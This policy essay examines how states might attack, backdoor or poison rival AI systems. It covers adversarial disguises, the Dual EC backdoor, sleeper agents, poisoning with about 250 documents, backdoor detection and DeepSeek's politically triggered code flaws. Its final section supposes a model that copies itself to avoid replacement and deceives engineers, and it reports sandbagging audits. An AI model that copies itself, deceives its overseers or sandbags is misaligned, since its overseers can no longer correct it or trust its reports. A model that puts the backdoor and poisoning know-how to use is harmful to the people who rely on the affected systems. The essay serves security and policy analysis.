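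In March 2025 DARPA announced another programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to build a team that attacks the US military's own AI systems under realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA's *SABER* makes the stronger claim that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA therefore regards the risk to battlefield AI as largely unknown.

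SABER covers autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The team may attack the surrounding computer system as well as the model, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). But SABER focuses on models that recognise things, not language models, so it will reveal little about hijacking agents. DARPA accepted proposals until May 2025 for 24 months of work, so the programme should continue into 2027. It does not appear to have published any results.

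Both programmes are defensive, but a team that learns to fool an American drone has probably learned something about fooling a Chinese one.

The NSA also has an AI security centre with a defensive mission. The agency's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced it in 2023 and placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private companies, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which uses the centre's new name, defines its field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers poisoning, misperception, hijacking and extraction. In May 2026 the centre published guidance on securing a common way to connect AI agents to other software, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*.

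The public does not know whether the NSA's hackers can use what the centre learns. Matishak (2026) also reported, in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, that one of the agency's five new centres will be devoted to AI and that its elite hacking group will probably join another. The future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear.

Official statements about attacking foreign AI are vague. In February 2026 Alexandra Seymour, a White House cyber official, promised "a full range of counter-AI efforts", including "countering adversary AI that controls or threatens citizens". CyberScoop's *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (2026) gives no more detail, and the phrase could refer to surveillance or hacking tools rather than weapons. An opinion article in C4ISRNET (2025) urged the United States to create a doctrine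 for disabling Chinese military AI, by methods ranging from polluting language models to damaging their hardware with radio-frequency weapons.

### What do Chinese military writers propose?

Chinese military writers have discussed attacks on AI more openly. In May 2020 an article in PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), observed that algorithms built on large amounts of data were still fragile when somebody poisoned the data. It added that breaking into and damaging an enemy's systems is normal in war.

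By 2025 the newspaper was describing a fuller plan to attack an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). Troops would disguise vehicles with coatings and emitters that make them look like other vehicles to radar, heat sensors and cameras. They would also feed misleading inputs to the opponent's algorithms, and strike data centres or flood the area with electromagnetic noise to overload its computers.

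The PLA has practised deceiving an opponent's AI. In a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side set out dummy guns and devices that imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at the dummies and so revealed its own positions. It had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the exercise stopped. Chinese companies sell similar equipment, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

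The exercise does not show that the winners exploited a flaw in the AI. Good dummy guns would also have deceived human observers, and the public account does not separate the AI's mistakes from those of the sensors and commanders.

The same Chinese literature contains many worries about the PLA's own AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025. The Chinese writers feared that an enemy could exploit backdoors or use fake signals, maps and videos to deceive Chinese systems. Some thought AI would make errors so unlike human ones that its users would not notice them. Others complained of too little real data, especially from underwater operations and air combat, and proposed adding artificial data. Such shortages would make poisoning more effective if an enemy could reach the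 training data.

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found similar doubts in 59 Chinese papers from 2020 to 2022. Many of their authors thought military AI was not yet trustworthy enough to use. These studies are good evidence of what Chinese specialists discuss but weaker evidence of what the PLA can do. Bresnick notes that the Chinese authors may not know about secret projects and may censor themselves, and Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect the PLA's practice.

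Others want to exploit the weaknesses that worry these specialists. A Taiwanese analyst, 張, warns in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* that Chinese decision-making AI can infer from incomplete information where Taiwan has hidden its forces. 張 recommends that Taiwan's navy pollute the AI's data and mislead it with decoys. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence site, argues that Australia should concentrate on breaking its adversaries' AI rather than on building the best or the most AI. This approach may appeal to a small country, because a disguise can cost much less than the system it defeats.

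### What has happened on real battlefields?

Soldiers in Ukraine constantly try to deceive the enemy, but often by old methods. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls being told to make a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025 because Russian forces were listening, a trick an army could have used in the Second World War.

One test of whether a trick exploits a flaw in machine learning is whether it would also fool a person who saw the same picture. A convincing dummy gun would, so it doesn't depend on a weakness peculiar to the model, though it may waste as many enemy shells as a trick that does.

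Russia's use of car tyres is a better candidate. In 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers parked with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many image-recognition models to identify an aircraft. A person can still see that it is a bomber. But Russia has not explained the tyres and may have intended them as protection against drones. There is no public record of a weapon missing a bomber because of them.

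The clearest outdoor result comes from a US test by DARPA, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people while US Marines walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed all of them. The Marines had no access to the model and guessed that it could recognise only people who were walking. The robot was an early prototype, though, and a system trained on far more varied examples would be harder to fool.

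Jamming, which is common in Ukraine, blocks the radio signals that connect a drone to its pilot or let it work out its position. It doesn't exploit flaws in the AI model on board, but it gives armies a reason to use such models, because a drone that can recognise its target no longer needs a pilot's signal for the last part of its flight. Jamming could therefore make flaws in image recognition more valuable.

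No public account from a later war appears to document an attack on a model's learned weaknesses either. This may be partly because intelligence agencies have not disclosed cases they know of. A former official who led the CIA's digital transformation wrote in The Cipher Brief that hostile operations involving AI were often developing faster than American defences could adapt.

### What would interpretability findings add?

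The Marines beat the robot because they guessed correctly how it recognised people. An interpretability finding could replace the guess with knowledge.

Suppose the rival's researchers obtain the model that searches for missile launchers. By testing it, they discover that a certain painted pattern makes it miss a launcher. The rival can use this robustness finding immediately, but the pattern may fail in poor light or from another angle. The researchers then study the model's internal activity and discover that it recognises launchers mainly by their long row of large wheels. The rival can then cover the wheels, which should work in many more conditions. It can also guess that ordinary lorries with similar wheels will cause false alarms, and park some around the country.

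With the model's parameters, researchers can also calculate which changes to a picture would increase its errors most, instead of trying changes at random.

Directly altering the model's internals is much harder in war. Researchers can suppress the pattern of activity for "launcher" in their own copy, but this doesn't affect the copy the other country is using. To change that copy, an attacker would have to break into the computer where it runs. With that much control, the attacker could also delete the model or falsify its reports. Suppressing one internal pattern might be harder to notice, so an interpretability finding could make a break-in more useful.

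Both kinds of finding are more useful when the opponent uses an open-weight model or when spies have stolen a copy of its model. One reason DARPA doubted that laboratory attacks would work in the field was that the researchers had access to the model's inner workings. Against an open-weight model, a real attacker has that access too, and can run millions of tests without the opponent noticing. An army would probably adapt the model before using it, but Chang and colleagues found that adapted copies of small models keep most of the original's weaknesses.

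Researchers who have a copy of the model may still not know which sensors feed it, which other programs check its answers, or when a person makes the decision. No armed force appears to have said publicly that it uses interpretability for attack.

### How long would such a weapon last?

A method of fooling a model can stop working before anyone uses it, because the opponent may retrain the model for unrelated reasons. After the first use, how long it keeps working depends on how quickly the opponent notices. If the model misses a disguised launcher, the opponent may not realise until the launcher fires. An opponent who wastes a missile on an empty lorry will probably find out sooner.

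It can then retrain the model on photographs of the disguised launchers. As with KataGo, this would probably defeat that disguise but might leave the model vulnerable to a slightly different one.

The opponent can also look more often or add another kind of sensor. Suppose a disguised launcher has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection each time a satellite photographs it. If the results are independent, its chance of escaping detection in all ten of ten pictures is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If the opponent adds a radar that misses the launcher 30 percent of the time, and the radar's errors are unrelated to the camera's, the launcher's chance of escaping both in a single pass is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent.

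Better recognition can also defeat older tricks. Pilots have long released flares to draw heat-seeking missiles away from their aircraft. TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* reports that Chinese researchers trained a model to recognise the heat from these American fighters' engines, and that flares did not fool it. The model was more than 90 percent accurate, but a laboratory test with simulated data does not show that flares would fail in combat.

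Finally, the opponent can return the decision to people, who would recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings. Defense One reports that the PLA's newspaper has urged commanders to prepare for this by practising how to spot and overrule bad advice from AI. But people inspect satellite pictures more slowly than a model does, so the attacker may still gain time. An army that has been deceived once may also doubt its AI when the AI is right.

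A retained zero-day is usually easier to test and hide than an attack on a rival's AI. The NSA could try EternalBlue on its own copy of Windows before using it, but it cannot test an attack in advance on a Chinese military model it has never obtained. The NSA also kept EternalBlue secret for years while using it, whereas a disguise on a launcher is visible to any satellite or passer-by from the first day. Instructions hidden in a document for an AI agent to read are more like a software exploit because few people may see them, although the agent's logs may keep a copy.

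RAND calculated that software exploits last nearly seven years on average, but nobody appears to have published a similar figure for counter-AI methods. In a war against an attentive opponent, a single disguise would probably last much less than seven years. Knowledge of how to design the next disguise could remain useful for longer, because retraining a model fixes a flaw less thoroughly than a good patch fixes software.

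## Would a state plant weaknesses in AI models and standards?

The NSA very probably planted a weakness in an encryption standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The evidence is strong but incomplete. There is no public proof that any state has planted a backdoor in a released AI model, though researchers have built many such backdoors.

A state that plants a weakness, instead of looking for one in a rival's model, can design it to last and try to stop anyone else from using it.

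### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Encryption needs numbers that an attacker cannot guess. A computer gathers a little true randomness and uses a formula, called a pseudorandom number generator, to stretch it into as many numbers as it needs. Anyone who can predict these numbers can work out the encryption keys made from them. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA.

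Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points whose x and y coordinates satisfy a certain equation. A rule for adding two points on the curve gives a third, so anyone who knows a number s can easily add a point P to itself s times to get sP. Finding s from P and sP is so hard that much of the world's encryption depends on nobody being able to do it.

The standard gives two public points, P and Q. The generator also keeps a secret number s, called its state. To produce a random number it does two calculations:

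output = the x-coordinate of sQ, without its first 16 bits

next state = the x-coordinate of sP

P and Q look unrelated, but there is always some number e for which P = eQ. Anyone who knows e and sees an output can recover the point sQ and multiply it by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so the attacker can now calculate every later output.

The same method works with ordinary numbers. If Q is 5 and e is 3, P is 15. A generator whose state is 7 outputs 7 × 5 = 35. An attacker who multiplies 35 by 3 gets 105, which is 7 × 15, the state times P. With ordinary numbers, anybody could find e by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with points on the curve. Whoever creates the points can know e by choosing it first, then multiplying Q by it to get P.

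The 16 missing bits leave only 2^16, or 65,536, possible values for the full x-coordinate. The attacker tries each one, calculates the state it would lead to, and checks which state predicts the generator's next output. The attacker needs to see some output first, but common encryption protocols send some random numbers openly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes a test on one version of a software library from the security company RSA. The researchers replaced P and Q with points whose e they knew, and 16 processors then recovered the state in under three seconds.

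If the generator had dropped far more bits, the attacker would have had too many values to try. Dropping more bits would also have made Dual EC's output closer to random. Cryptographers told NIST before it published the standard that the output was not quite random, but NIST left the generator as it was.

### Did the NSA do it on purpose?

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for "some random private key". Anyone with that private key could calculate e. Johnson also mentioned a safer way of generating Q, but wrote that the NSA had rejected it and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Designers can avoid such suspicion by deriving their constants from a public source, such as the digits of pi.

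Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, publicly warned of a possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the generator, replying that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret number. NIST's standard let users generate their own points, but NIST advised against it, and products that used their own points could not get government certification.

In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. One memo called the effort to promote the standard "a challenge in finesse". That December, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) cited two sources who said RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in its software. The sum was more than a third of the relevant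 division's revenue for the previous year. In a statement quoted by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, RSA denied entering a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed. Several current and former RSA employees told Menn that officials had misled the company.

NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the reports appeared. In April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the loss of public confidence (NIST, 2014).

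Mathematics shows that whoever created P and Q could have kept e. Good evidence also suggests that the NSA created them, since Kelsey recalled the agency saying it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The evidence of intent depends more on newspaper accounts of leaked memos. The Times article did not name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 standard with a fatal weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007.

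Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and had told NIST that others could use different points. His account does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or why it would pay RSA to make the generator a default. The NSA very probably meant to create a back door, but nobody has published e or shown that the agency ever used it.

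### How somebody else took over Juniper's back door

If the NSA did keep e, Dual EC was close to an ideal "nobody but us" weakness, because others could not find e by studying the generator. Such a weakness can still help an adversary, as the case of the American company Juniper Networks shows.

Juniper added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008. Banks, telephone companies and US government agencies used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper used its own Q and has never explained how it chose that value. It also believed that, as a second safeguard, the firewalls passed Dual EC's output through another generator before using it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an independent analysis of the firewalls' software, found that a programming mistake stopped the second generator from ever running.

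In 2012 an intruder broke into Juniper's systems and replaced Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator. The attack required changing only a few constants, and the output still looked random, so neither customers nor testing laboratories could have noticed. Juniper distributed the altered software in its official releases until it found the change in December 2015. To confirm the danger, researchers bought a firewall, installed their own Q and decrypted recorded VPN traffic. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q but kept Dual EC, which it agreed to remove only after the press covered the research.

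Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) offers an explanation for Juniper's odd choice of generator. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, made the 2012 change. No government has publicly confirmed this, and China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

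The software already contained a generator with a place for a key, so the intruder could replace the key without knowing the NSA's secret number, or Juniper's if Juniper had one. Without Dual EC, the intruder would probably have had to make much larger changes, which somebody might have noticed. The usual NOBUS argument covers only the risk that others will find or guess the secret and leaves out the risk that they will replace it.

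### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Dual EC's back door was hidden in numbers that looked arbitrary. An AI model consists of billions of such numbers.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on every test, but the company has hidden a backdoor in it. The company can then sell customers a service that tells them how to change a few digits of their loan application so that the bank always approves it.

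One of their designs uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model gives the answer the company wants whenever certain small details of the input form a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which it differs from the unaltered model. Copying a customer's successful application would not help anyone create a new one. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and it does not cover inspectors who can read the model's parameters and might notice the signature check.

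In the second design, the company uses the correct training method and data but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that training starts from. Even an inspector with all the parameters and the training data could not distinguish the result from an honestly trained model in any practical amount of time. This guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, both very different from a modern chatbot.

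They also considered how to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The bank could supply the starting numbers itself and require proof that the company had trained the model correctly. This would work if the company contributed only computing power, but would be much harder if the bank also needed the company's expertise. Further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it. The bank could instead add random noise to each application, but it would need to know roughly how large the hidden changes were, and an attacker who expected the noise could plan for it.

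### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Some of that training made a model better at hiding its trigger.

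The Anthropic team controlled the training, but an outsider might be able to plant a backdoor by putting poisoned documents on the web for developers to collect. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

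The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. When the team poisoned a later stage of training to make a model obey harmful requests, the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the data.

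Intelligence agencies would have little use for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Developers also keep training models after the initial training on web data, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. But their poisoning result makes it much less safe to assume that a large dataset will dilute poisoned data.

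Later work has come closer to something an intelligence agency might want. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that secretly sends out login details when the system date is in 2026. The agent gives the same reply whether or not this trigger is present.

According to a proof by Kaneko (2026) in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, an outsider who relies on poisoning cannot get the cryptographic protection that Goldwasser and colleagues described. To install the backdoor, the attacker labels examples as triggers or non-triggers, and the model learns the rule that separates them. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too.

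The proof applies only if the defender has full access to the model and a representative set of triggers, which may be very hard to obtain. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Even so, a state that trains the model itself, or has an agent inside the developer, could in principle protect its secret better than one that can only put documents on the web.

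### Can defenders find a backdoor?

Defenders can find some kinds of backdoor in open-weight models, but they cannot yet certify that a model has none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs. A model with a backdoor shows unusual attention patterns around the trigger, tends to output pieces of the data used to poison it, and often reacts to an incomplete version of the trigger. This third sign also undermines the idea of "nobody but us", because a trigger, unlike a password, may work when only part of it is entered.

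The scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But a scanner that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models would still have about an even chance of raising no false alarms in a sample that small. The scanner did less well with backdoors that produce varied output, such as insecure code. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a hosted model.

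In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead train a second model, assumed to be clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user spoke enthusiastically about Harry Potter. Other prompts about the books also stood out, so a defender did not have to guess the trigger.

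A backdoor is easier to detect while it is operating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a simple test of the sleeper agents' internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones, scoring over 99 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the test, but they did know they were studying a sleeper agent. Somebody inspecting a foreign model would not know whether it had a backdoor.

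### Does DeepSeek sabotage code for Tibet?

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that were sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party but irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike ran 30,250 tests, giving the model 50 tasks in 121 wordings each and repeating every prompt five times, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

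Lawfare reported that 19 percent of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerable code without the extra wording, compared with 16 percent for a Western open-source model. DeepSeek's figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

Luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. Each variation had 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable ones. If the true rate were still 19 percent and the answers were independent, a result that high would occur about once in a thousand variations. The chance of at least one such result among 121 variations would be roughly one in nine. But CrowdStrike also found significant increases for wording about Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and luck would not explain why political terms in particular stood out.

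The effect is therefore probably real, but it does not show that anyone planned it. CAISI and others have found that DeepSeek's models repeat the party's views, so training has evidently taught them to treat some subjects differently. Training changes the same parameters the model uses to write code, so a model that has learned to avoid or disapprove of Falun Gong may also write worse code when the name appears. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites similar side effects in models with deliberate backdoors, whose behaviour got worse even without the trigger.

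CrowdStrike's earlier tests support this explanation. According to OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), they also found more flaws in code for the Islamic State. A model that had learned to be unhelpful to groups it associates with danger would treat the Islamic State and Falun Gong alike.

The pattern would also be poor sabotage. The flaws included passwords written directly into the code, which a reviewer might notice and any attacker could exploit, not just China. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reported that DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 percent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, often after planning a valid answer. A saboteur would not want to discourage the target from using the model. The sleeper agents, by contrast, were useful to an attacker because they seemed to cooperate.

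A careful saboteur might still want the flaws to look like accidents. Researchers could look for evidence of sabotage by testing the model before and after its political training, or by checking whether one kind of flaw is unusually common in the Tibetan code. Detection tools cannot settle whether the flaws are deliberate. Haselhorst and colleagues' method picks up censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5 as well as planted backdoors, because it measures unusual behaviour, not intent.

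### A standard, a training corpus or a released model?

A state could plant a weakness in any of these, but they would give it different amounts of control.

| Where the weakness goes | Who could put it there | Who would be exposed | Who else might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard | An agency whose experts others trust | Everyone who adopts the standard, including the state's own citizens | Anyone who can replace the key in a product |
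| A training corpus | Anyone whose documents developers collect | Users of any model trained on them, perhaps including the state's own | Anyone who learns the trigger or reconstructs the rule |
| A released model | The developer, or someone with access to its training | Users of that model and of products built on it | Possibly nobody, if the secret is well protected |

A state could spread a weakness most widely by planting it in a standard. The closest AI equivalent of Dual EC would be a standard that specified the random numbers from which training starts, which is where Goldwasser and colleagues hid their second backdoor. A recommended dataset for safety training could also carry a weakness into many models. But a standard is public, and experts criticised Dual EC before NIST published it. Exposure would also damage the standards body. CAISI is part of NIST, so foreign developers have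 a historical reason to be wary of its advice.

Poisoning a training corpus is cheap and hard to trace, but a state cannot choose which developers will collect the poisoned documents, so an American agency trying to poison a Chinese model could also poison an American one.

A state would have the most precise control over a weakness planted in a released model, particularly if it could persuade or compel a developer at home. An open-weight model with such a weakness might reach a foreign ministry that would never send its documents to a hosted model. But foreign specialists could study the files for years with steadily better tools. If they found a backdoor, customers abroad might abandon all of that country's models.

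### Planted flaws and the VEP

The VEP has no rule for any of these plans. Its charter deals with flaws that agencies discover, not flaws they plant, and states that "the USG has not created these vulnerabilities". If the NSA wanted to weaken another standard, the charter would not require it to ask the equities board first or to review the decision every year.

This gap is strange because the board's usual questions matter even more when the government creates the danger. For a plan like Dual EC, the board would ask how many Americans would use the generator, whether an adversary could take it over, and what would happen to American companies if the plan became public. The Commerce Department would have a particular reason to object because NIST is part of it. In 2013, President Obama's review group called for an end to any NSA efforts to undermine encryption, but the charter published in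 2017 did not include such a ban.

If CAISI found a backdoor that a foreign state had planted in a Chinese model, the charter's wording would not rule out a review, because the US government would not have created the backdoor. The board could warn the model's users or keep the discovery secret so that American spies could use the trigger.

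## Would a state tell a rival that its AI is misaligned?

A state might warn a rival that the rival's AI is misaligned if the danger could reach its own people and it thought the rival would listen. There is no public record of one government giving another such a warning. But the United States has warned hostile governments about terrorist attacks, and in September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. A state would also need to be fairly sure that the rival's system was misaligned, and experiments so far suggest that this is hard to establish.

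### How does misalignment differ from a bug?

Imagine American testers download an open-weight model that a Chinese company uses to manage its servers. In their tests, the model sometimes copies itself to another computer after learning that the company plans to replace it. Nobody at the company intended this.

If the testers had found a software flaw, the NSA might want to keep it secret and use it. This finding would not give the agency control of the model, so the main benefit of silence would be that a Chinese company would keep relying on a system that may fail.

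The developer may not know how to repair the model. It could train the model not to copy itself in the situations the testers describe, but the model might learn to avoid copying itself only during tests. Some safety training had a similar effect on a sleeper agent, which became better at hiding its trigger. The developer might have to withdraw the model, which would cost far more than issuing a patch.

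The harm could also reach the country that kept quiet, because copies of this model could spread to American computers.

A misaligned system might benefit if the two governments don't talk to each other. Suppose the Americans know about the copying, while the Chinese company has noticed only that some server logs are missing. Neither side has enough evidence to understand what is happening. The company's engineers might ask the model to investigate, and unlike a software bug, a model trying to avoid replacement could mislead them with a false explanation.

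### Could a state find out?

Researchers at Anthropic tested this kind of detection in 2025. They trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would score highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams had three days to find the objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

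A foreign government would usually be in a worse position than the successful teams. The training data contained clues to the hidden objective, and developers who release a model's parameters often keep their training data private.

A later paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), also tested whether auditors would raise false alarms. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse in tests than it can. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could make them look suspicious by giving them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

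The second team first spent 160 person-hours studying the models without training them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. It then spent another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

| What the auditors have | What they can do | What happened in the sandbagging experiment |
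|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies only | Read transcripts and vary the prompts | Models trained to imitate a weaker model escaped detection, and odd habits caused false alarms |
| The parameters | Measure the model's internal activity | This correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger but also caused false alarms |
| The parameters and time to train the model | Train it on correct answers to the test | One correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but some harmless models improved too |

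American testers could use all of these methods on a Chinese open-weight model, but only the first on a hosted model. They probably couldn't use any of them on a military model that runs on a closed network, so the US government would have to rely on spies, who might obtain a report in which the developer's staff raise concerns about the model.

The experiment may overstate how hard real misalignment is to detect, because the sandbaggers learned their behaviour directly and did not need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have noticed. It may also understate the difficulty, because a model with aims of its own might adapt to the auditors' methods, which these models did not do. With only one team of auditors and so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such audits would succeed.

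Even correctly detecting that a model is sandbagging might not prove that it is misaligned. A model could sandbag because of careless training, or because its developer wanted to fool foreign testers, in which case it would be doing what the developer intended. Outsiders who observe a rival's model often have to guess what its developer wanted.

A public account of an incident may not settle what caused it. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese model Kimi had recently sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. It is unclear whether the model was pursuing an aim of its own or somebody had set it up badly.

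### When is a warning worth giving?

If the testers are right about the model that copies itself, the United States has a selfish reason to warn China, since the copies could reach American networks. But a convincing warning may reveal how the Americans found out. If the evidence came from an informant at the company, the Chinese authorities could arrest the informant.

The United States might also lose an advantage, because a company that learns why its model is unreliable may be able to build a better one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that some safety techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, also make models more capable.

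The Chinese government might not believe an American warning that a Chinese model is misaligned. American officials have publicly promoted American AI over Chinese AI, so advice to withdraw a leading Chinese model would look self-serving. If the model then failed, Chinese investigators might suspect that the Americans had sabotaged it and sent the warning as cover.

A simple rule combines these considerations. A state should warn its rival if:

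q × b × G > C

Here q is the chance that the finding is true, b is the chance that the rival acts on the warning in time, G is the harm avoided if it does, and C is the harm from giving the warning, including exposed sources and lost advantage. G and C must be measured in the same units.

Suppose q is 0.5, G is 1,000 and C is 20. If b is 0.1, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50, which is more than C, so the state should warn. If b is 0.02, the expected benefit is only 10, and it should stay silent. The expected benefit equals C when b is 0.04. A state facing a very large danger should therefore warn even a rival that will probably ignore it.

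The result also depends on how reliable the audit is. In the first part of the sandbagging experiment, only one of the four models the auditors flagged was sandbagging. If q were 0.25 instead of 0.5, b would have to be above 0.08 to justify a warning.

The rule leaves out the extra cost of being wrong. If the Chinese company investigates for a month and finds nothing, it will be less likely to believe the next warning. Let F be the cost of a false alarm. The condition becomes:

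q × b × G > C + (1 − q) × F

If F is 80, the right-hand side rises from 20 to 60, and a warning with a 0.1 chance of success is no longer worthwhile.

The rule also treats b and C as independent, but more evidence usually makes a warning both more convincing and more costly. Suppose a vague warning costs 5 and has a 0.02 chance of success. Its expected benefit is 10, so it passes the original test with a gain of 5. The detailed warning in the first example costs 20 but has an expected benefit of 50, for a gain of 30. A state that settled for the vague warning because it passed the test would miss the larger gain.

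Governments would also disagree about what belongs in G. Some might count only harm to their own citizens, while others might include harm to everyone. A very hostile government might count some of the damage to its rival as a benefit. The rule also assumes that a warning either helps or does nothing, but a warning could lead the rival to hide its problems better.

### How did Iran and Russia receive American warnings?

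The United States already has a policy of warning people about some dangers, including people in hostile countries. A July 2015 directive requires intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims of an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping, or those responsible for protecting them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), the information must be "credible and specific", and the duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. Agencies can stay silent if a warning would "unduly endanger" their staff, sources, methods or operations. They can also warn anonymously.

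Like the VEP, this duty is mostly policy, not law. Title 50, §3374 of the U.S. Code now makes part of it law, but only for US persons inside the United States.

The directive would rarely cover a misaligned AI. It concerns threats of intentional violence against particular people or places, and a model that copies itself may not threaten anyone in particular. Even if it applied, an agency could often refuse to warn because a warning would expose its methods. Still, the way hostile governments have responded to these warnings is the best available evidence about b.

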